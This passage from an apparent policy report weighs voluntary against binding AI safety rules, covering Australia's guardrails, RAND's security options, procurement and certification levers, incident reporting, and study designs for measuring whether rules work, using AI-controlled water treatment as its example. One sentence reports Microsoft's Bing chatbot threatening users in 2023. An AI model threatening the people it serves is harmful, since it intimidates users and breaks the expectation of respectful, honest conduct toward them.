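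In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human control and record-keeping, for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. On the same day it published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, nine of them nearly identical to the mandatory ones. The tenth mandatory guardrail was an assessment to show that a system complied, while the tenth voluntary one was consultation with the people affected. The government was therefore fairly sure what good practice looked like, but had yet to decide whether to make it compulsory and check that companies followed it.

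In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had looked for gaps in existing law. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, but that figure doesn't measure what the guardrails would have cost. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan dropped the guardrails in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

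The guardrails never took effect, so we can't tell from Australia's experience whether they would have been expensive or useful. The government changed its mind because of a plausible argument, without evidence from a trial. It could have tested the guardrails in one sector for two years and measured what companies spent and what inspectors found.

Australia's waterworks are still subject to binding rules. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament has since strengthened, requires many operators to maintain a programme for managing serious risks, including cyber risks. A regulator could ask how that programme deals with an AI model that sets the chlorine dose. The case for voluntary AI rules is most persuasive when, as here, binding rules still cover the plant. But this arrangement works only if the people who enforce the Act understand the AI models that operators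 use.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Many American opponents of regulation argue that it would help China. If the United States slows its developers and China doesn't slow its own, a rival government may end up controlling the most capable models, and the American rules won't have made anyone safer. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) calls unilateral restraint "a strategic liability" and argues that no government can credibly restrain its companies unless rivals such as China accept a comparable commitment. That argument supports seeking an agreement with China as much as it supports having no rules.

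How far a rule sets a developer back depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If the government reviews each model for 30 days before release, the lead of the developer's products will shrink to about five months and stay there, because research continues during the reviews. But if a rule takes up a tenth of the researchers' time and slows progress by a tenth, the developer loses 2.4 months of its lead over two years, and the loss keeps growing. Opponents therefore have a better case against heavy continuous duties than against a short review.

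No one seems to have measured how much any safety rule has slowed a frontier developer. Mitch and colleagues mention the risk of giving foreign competitors an advantage but don't estimate it. Security rules could protect the American lead, since foreign spies may steal a model from a poorly secured lab. China also has binding rules. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion, though it is largely concerned with political content.

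The argument that rules would give China an advantage has very little force for operators. A water utility in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Shanghai, so making it practise a manual takeover every month wouldn't help China. A rule for operators would also apply whether the utility had bought an American model or a Chinese one. In a conflict, a better-protected water supply would be an advantage.

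### RAND's four options

Lawmakers don't have to choose between a pledge and a full licensing system. Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to make frontier developers protect their models against theft and misuse. They first identified four elements that the older regimes depended on: an organisation able to run the regime, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less widely and left more gaps in their security. They then rated the options:

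| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval needed for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The first option would need an act of Congress. Developers of models trained with enough computing power would face inspections, government hacking tests and penalties, and the regulator could suspend their operations. The last option would offer these developers shared intelligence, staff vetting and similar help without requiring them to improve.

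These ratings are expert judgements, not measured effects. Mitch and colleagues say too little data on companies' security is public to show which existing regime works best. Some ratings also follow from the definitions, since a law that covers every high-risk developer is bound to have better coverage than a club that developers can decline to join. The "high" rating for government standards assumes a capable regulator, but the study describes regulators that ran short of staff. Because the study is about developers, its top-rated option might not address a small predictive model in a waterworks.

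Even so, industry certification has the same burden rating in the table as pure self-regulation, and better ratings for both security and compliance. A company that opposes legislation because of its burden would therefore need another reason to reject certification.

### Purchasing, certification and codes

Several arrangements give a voluntary standard some force without imposing it on everyone. Each takes effect only when something triggers it and leaves some parties uncovered.

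| Arrangement | What triggers it | Whom or what it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | A company wants to sell to the government | Companies that don't, and most private customers |
| Industry certification | A company joins, or its partners insist on a certificate | Companies that can do without one |
| Codes with legal effect | A company that has a legal duty, or fears a lawsuit, adopts the code | Activities that the underlying law doesn't cover |
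| Pledges written into law | A legislature or a budget office acts | Anyone outside that body's authority |

Purchasing conditions work quickly because a government can set them without a new law, but compliance still needs checking. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until a 2019 audit of a sample found that they hadn't consistently put the required controls in place. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract. A buyer can also use its power to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use" of Claude.

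Federal conditions don't bind a private utility, or a city that buys its own software. But most Americans get their water from publicly owned systems, so cities and states could adopt the same conditions. Congress could also attach them to grants. A company selling dosing software to a hundred towns would then probably meet the conditions in all its products, since maintaining a less safe version would cost more than it saved.

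Certification is strongest when somebody can exclude a company that lacks a certificate. The payment card standard works this way, because a shop that can't take cards loses customers at once. Frontier developers face no equivalent, though large cloud companies or insurers could perhaps fill that role. Google's Kent Walker proposes an industry-backed, federally overseen organisation that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Walker (2026) likens this to how other critical sectors are managed. The closest match is electricity, where industry writes the standards but compliance is compulsory.

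ARI wants any federal framework to go further. It argues that developers should contribute expertise but government must have the final say over mandatory standards, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write their own rules. This argument is convincing where most of the harm falls on people outside those companies. Walker's organisation could be a useful first step if Congress gave it the power to make its audits compulsory later.

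The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models differs because the companies that sign it already have legal duties under the AI Act. Following the code helps them show that they comply, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity, under which the law assumes that a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Only official harmonised standards give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

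Signatories also have to interpret the code. One of its commitments requires them to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to read this one commitment, with a detailed checklist. A code can be clarified faster than a statute, an advantage over putting everything into law. The code also has a regulator behind it. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

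BBB National Programs points out that American regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points. Ohio, Utah and some other states go further and give an organisation a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme follows a recognised standard. Clinton wants similar protection for AI developers and users who adopt recognised security practices.

A legal defence of this kind rewards careful companies, but it can also discourage them from doing more than the code requires. In the earlier example, outsiders could sue for only $150 million of their $450 million in losses, and the $2 million shut-off paid for itself if the utility expected at least one in three of those lawsuits to succeed. If the code didn't mention shut-offs and following it defeated every lawsuit, the shut-off would again be worth only $1 million a year to the utility. To avoid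 this, the code would have to include the shut-off, and somebody would have to keep the code up to date.

### Turning pledges into law

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) argues that voluntary frameworks should be the first stage of binding ones. Liu compares two American frameworks, only one of which gained legal force.

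The successful one is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began as voluntary guidance in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around its headings. In 2017 President Trump made it compulsory for those agencies and gave them 90 days to report on how they were following it. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its technology budget. The framework then spread to contractors through purchasing rules, and several states wrote it into the legal defences they offer companies that suffer data breaches.

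President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, published in 2012, was the unsuccessful one. He promised to work with Congress to make it law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry called it excessive, privacy groups thought it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress introduced it. Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the government controlled the budgets of the agencies that had to follow the cybersecurity framework, but had no such power over Facebook or Google.

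Two cases can't prove this explanation, but it is plausible and suggests that the government could use its purchases of AI in the same way. The precedent is less encouraging for infrastructure. The cybersecurity framework grew out of an order on protecting critical infrastructure, yet Liu notes that it is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies more than a decade later. The method worked on government agencies and contractors but left out many of the plants it was meant to protect.

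Companies sometimes want their pledges written into law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a frontier developer published a blueprint in June 2026 that proposes putting the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute that would override state laws. The developer would have one set of rules to follow instead of several, and the public would have rules that apply nationwide. But states would lose the power to respond if those rules proved too weak, as California's did when they didn't require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

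Some supporters of voluntary schemes want legislation for a different reason. Steidler, in *Beware of Today’s Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, welcomes a voluntary testing framework but expects other developers to eventually get around it and later presidents to revoke it. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but warns that other questions remain unanswered. If Congress writes the accord into law, it could keep the four layers of checks and add what they lack, such as an auditor the company doesn't choose and a duty to share serious findings with the utilities that depend on the model.

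## What data would show which side is right

Evidence can settle this argument only if both sides make predictions beforehand that are precise enough to be proved wrong. Otherwise, each side could explain a disaster without changing its mind. If Congress had put the White House accord into law, opponents could blame the law for taking up engineers' time with paperwork, and supporters could say it was too weak. If the accord had stayed voluntary, its defenders could blame one careless company.

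### What each side should predict

The table compares plants that follow voluntary principles with similar plants under a binding rule. A near miss is a fault that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The numbers are examples, and the two sides could negotiate them before anyone collects data.

| Measure | If voluntary principles are enough | If binding rules are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Nine of the ten plants that could do the most damage join within two years | At least three of the ten stay out |
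| Safeguards in place on inspection | Voluntary plants pass within 5 percentage points as often | Voluntary plants pass at least 20 points less often |
| Time to fix a known fault | No longer at voluntary plants | At least twice as long when the repair is expensive |
| Near misses per 1,000 hours of AI control | No more at voluntary plants | At least 50 per cent more |
| Serious harm | No more at voluntary plants | About twice as much |

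Some supporters of compulsion argue that plants neglect safeguards because outsiders bear most of the harm. If so, voluntary plants should do well on safeguards that protect their own equipment and badly on those that protect other people. Members of Responsible Care had roughly that record on accidents and pollution. At a waterworks, an inspector could check the limit on pump speed, which mainly saves the utility from burst mains, and the chlorine cut-off, which mainly protects customers. If voluntary plants lack both equally often, their managers probably don't understand the danger, and better guidance might be all they need.

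Opponents of binding rules expect them to shift engineers from testing to paperwork and to keep old equipment in use. If engineers at plants under such a rule spend as many hours on testing as before and replace outdated sensors as quickly, that objection is wrong for those plants.

### Why counting disasters takes too long

Suppose there are two groups of 100 similar plants. The voluntary group averages four serious incidents a year, and the group under binding rules averages two. The rules halve the risk, but a researcher couldn't be sure of that from the yearly counts alone. In about 27 per cent of years, the voluntary group would by chance have as few incidents as the other group, or fewer.

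Researchers usually want a test that would find a difference by mistake only 5 per cent of the time (the significance level) and would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time (the power). If the rule did nothing, each incident would be equally likely to happen in either group. If it halves the danger, two-thirds of incidents will happen in the voluntary group. The number of incidents needed to tell these apart is:

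[(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Together the two groups have six incidents a year, so reaching 68 would take over eleven years. By then the voluntary group would have had about 23 more serious incidents than the other group, and the plants would have replaced their AI several times. If the rule prevented only a quarter of incidents, the researchers would need about 380 incidents, which would take about 55 years.

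Plants can go years without an incident even when the underlying risk is significant. If each plant has a yearly incident rate of r, the chance of seeing no incidents in n plant-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So zero incidents in n plant-years still allows a rate of up to about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If a hundred plants go five years without an incident, that is 500 plant-years, and the true rate could still be 0.6 per cent a year for each plant, or one serious incident across the group every 20 months on average.

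This calculation assumes the plants fail independently. If all 100 use the same model, one fault could affect them all at once, and there are only five years of data on that risk.

### Tests that could give an answer within a year

Safeguards fail much more often than plants do, so researchers can learn faster by testing safeguards. At a waterworks, for example, an inspector could arrive at night, send a false high-chlorine reading to the control room and time how long the operator takes to switch to manual control. A second engineer would stand by to make sure the test didn't affect anyone's water. The operator shouldn't know when the test is coming, and the person who scores the recording of the test shouldn't know whether the plant is under a binding rule.

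If 60 per cent of voluntary plants and 80 per cent of the others would pass, researchers need to test only about 82 plants in each group to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Two teams each visiting two plants a week would finish in 41 weeks.

The researchers should choose the plants at random, because an inspector who starts with the most worrying plants will make the whole industry look bad. But letting plants refuse will bias the sample. Suppose the researchers invite 82 plants with voluntary safeguards and 40 refuse. If 80 per cent of the willing plants pass, the voluntary group looks as good as the regulated one, even if only 40 per cent of those that refused would have passed. The inspections must therefore be compulsory for the test to be fair.

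The best design would also choose at random which plants have to comply first. A regulator with enough staff to supervise only half of its plants in the first year could draw lots, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned auditors to factories. The plants chosen to go first would have a year less to prepare than the others, but a regulator with too few inspectors would have to start with some plants before others anyway.

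Legislatures rarely draw lots, so researchers more often have to compare companies that a law covers with companies it doesn't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

Effect of the law = (change at covered plants) − (change at uncovered plants)

Suppose the share of covered plants that pass the takeover test rises from 50 to 75 per cent after a law takes effect, while the share of uncovered plants that pass rises from 45 to 60 per cent. The law's estimated effect is (75 − 50) − (60 − 45) = 10 percentage points. Counting only the covered plants would attribute all 25 points to the law, although 15 of them probably came from better software or greater awareness that helped both groups.

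The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law. Researchers can partly check this by testing the plants several times before the law takes effect. The assumption is doubtful when a law follows a disaster in the group it covers, because the disaster gave those plants a reason to be more careful even without the law.

### Which legal dates allow a comparison

Several dates in the next two years would allow such comparisons, if somebody measures the "before" in time.

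| Date | What changes | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Developers above and below $500 million in revenue | Few developers, and the small ones build different models |
| Late January 2027 at the earliest | South Korea can start fining companies | High-impact AI and other AI, before and after fines | The maximum fine is tiny |
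| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for AI in infrastructure begin | Designated operators and similar ones without the designation | Many systems installed earlier are exempt |
| During 2028 | Illinois requires annual audits | Large developers before and after their first audit | Almost no large developer is left out |

The date when fines become possible in South Korea is unusually informative because the duties have already applied since January 2026. If high-impact systems improve after that date and nothing improves elsewhere, that would suggest that penalties have an effect beyond that of the duties alone. If high-impact systems don't improve either, the result would be hard to interpret, because the fines may be too small.

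The EU's date is the most useful one for studying infrastructure. But some suppliers had already prepared for the original deadline of August 2026, so part of the law's effect may come before anyone measures it. California's rules may also change during any comparison, because *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

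All these comparisons understate a law's effect when companies respond by changing their products everywhere. Suppose a law raises the pass rate at covered plants by 20 points, but half of the uncovered plants buy from suppliers that build the same safeguards into every product. The pass rate at uncovered plants then rises by 10 points, and difference-in-differences gives an effect of 10, half the true figure. The problem is nearly total for frontier developers, because a company that trains one model for the whole world can't train it more safely for New York than for Texas. A comparison between states could therefore find no effect even if the law had greatly changed how developers train their models.

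Utilities are easier to compare because each serves one area. Researchers could record which supplier's software each plant uses and leave out uncovered plants whose supplier also sells to covered ones. That would shrink the sample but make the comparison fairer.

### The American reporting rule that is still waiting

Inspections show whether safeguards work, but regulators also need reports of failures. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 out of concern that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major attacks, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to Federal News Network's *Ahead of mandatory rules, CISA unveils new cyber incident reporting portal*. They would have to report serious cyber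 incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

None of these organisations has to report to CISA yet, as the requirement currently applies only to federal civilian agencies. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 10 November. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less burden, so the final rule may cover fewer organisations.

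CIRCIA reports will also miss many of the AI failures this dispute is about. On its new reporting form, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. If a model mistakenly added too much chlorine to the water, with no attacker involved, the utility probably wouldn't have a cyber incident to report. CISA could partly fix this by asking every victim whether an AI system caused the incident, made it worse or failed to stop it.

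When reporting becomes compulsory, the number of reports will jump even if attacks are no more frequent, and this can make a good safety rule look harmful. Suppose voluntary plants have 200 near misses and report 20 per cent of them, while plants under a binding rule have 100 and report 90 per cent. The official figures will be 40 and 90, so the safer group will look more than twice as dangerous. A regulator could avoid this by making both groups report for a year before the safety rule starts, and by counting near misses from automatic logs where it can.

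### State and European reports

California will publish its first annual summary of AI safety incidents in 2027. According to CalMatters (2025), it will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved. Researchers therefore won't be able to match incidents with a company's safeguards. Because so few developers are covered, the summary may also contain only a handful of cases. The state can share the incident reports themselves with other government bodies, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, so a public research agency could perhaps study them in confidence.

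European reports should cover more kinds of AI, but they will be split between the EU's AI Office, which receives reports from providers of the largest general-purpose models, and national authorities, which receive reports on high-risk systems. Nobody has a duty to combine the reports or publish them, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The reports could still be valuable if they are detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. A regulator would learn more from a few reports that identify which safeguard failed than from a count of many incidents.

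### What news-based databases miss

Most public data on AI failures come from databases that collect news stories, such as the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works for self-driving cars. It compares cases in the database with compulsory company reports from California, using data from 2019 to early 2025. The state requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year.

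The two sources barely matched. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Sorting each month into one of six phases of danger gave the same phase for both sources 15 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

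Some of this mismatch may arise because the database included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few cases outside California, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no journalist would cover. Even so, if news coverage tracks car crashes on public streets this poorly, it will probably do worse with faults inside a fenced-off pumping station.

The databases' errors also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public excitement about AI increases the number of reported incidents, and that the number may later fall as AI becomes familiar and journalists lose interest. Companies' own figures are biased differently because a company that spends more on detecting misuse finds more of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so a small supplier of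 dosing software could have a terrible record and never appear.

A single entry can also distort a count of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The entries they found covered 2 such conversations in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

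Incident counts also need a denominator. Using company statements and surveys, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots failed in 2.4 million conversations in which Americans sought help with self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates rest on rough assumptions, and in the researchers' own model there was only a 59 per cent chance that chatbots were becoming safer per use while their use grew. For infrastructure, the equivalent denominator is the number of hours that AI controls equipment. Plants could easily log these hours, and without them nobody can tell whether a rise in incidents is due to worse AI or greater use of it.

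### How much evidence should come before a rule

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence governments should have before they regulate. In September 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

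Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could later appear in court. A good record can also end suddenly, as it did when the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986 after nine successful missions. Those nine successes were compatible with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, according to the exact version of the 3/n calculation, which is used here because there were so few flights.

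Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, such as a ban on AI control of chlorine. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully met only one in February 2025, by having a government AI institute.

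Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the duties would be a burden, and they reply that leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules later, and they reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is its purpose. The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker for small suppliers, which have made no such promises. Water utilities' incomplete risk assessments also show that a duty to produce documents may not produce much evidence unless somebody checks them.

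Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The 17 also called for transparency and for reports of harm after a model's release. Bommasani later became a lead writer of a report for California's governor by Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which accepts prediction and analysis as evidence alongside observed harm. The two camps therefore largely agree on process rules but still differ over how much proof a substantive rule needs.

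For infrastructure, the answer depends on the cost of waiting. The earlier shut-off, at $2 million a year per plant, was worth requiring if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of working, which is far below the standard of a significance test. If the binding rule in the eleven-year comparison works, and each serious incident costs society $500 million, waiting eleven years for proof would cost about $11 billion in incidents that the rule would have prevented. But waiting could be worthwhile if a blind test could answer the question in 41 weeks, especially when the equipment would be expensive to remove.

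Bommasani and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a response. They want a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, with policies to adopt if those events occur. Transformer, an AI news site, says this closely resembles the if-then commitments in companies' own safety policies. A company can rewrite its own commitment when the condition is about to be met, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A legislature could make such a change much harder by enacting the condition and the response together. For example, a law could make monthly takeover drills compulsory from 2029 if fewer than 80 per cent of large waterworks pass a blind test in 2028. Someone who thinks voluntary principles work should expect that the drills would never become compulsory under this law.
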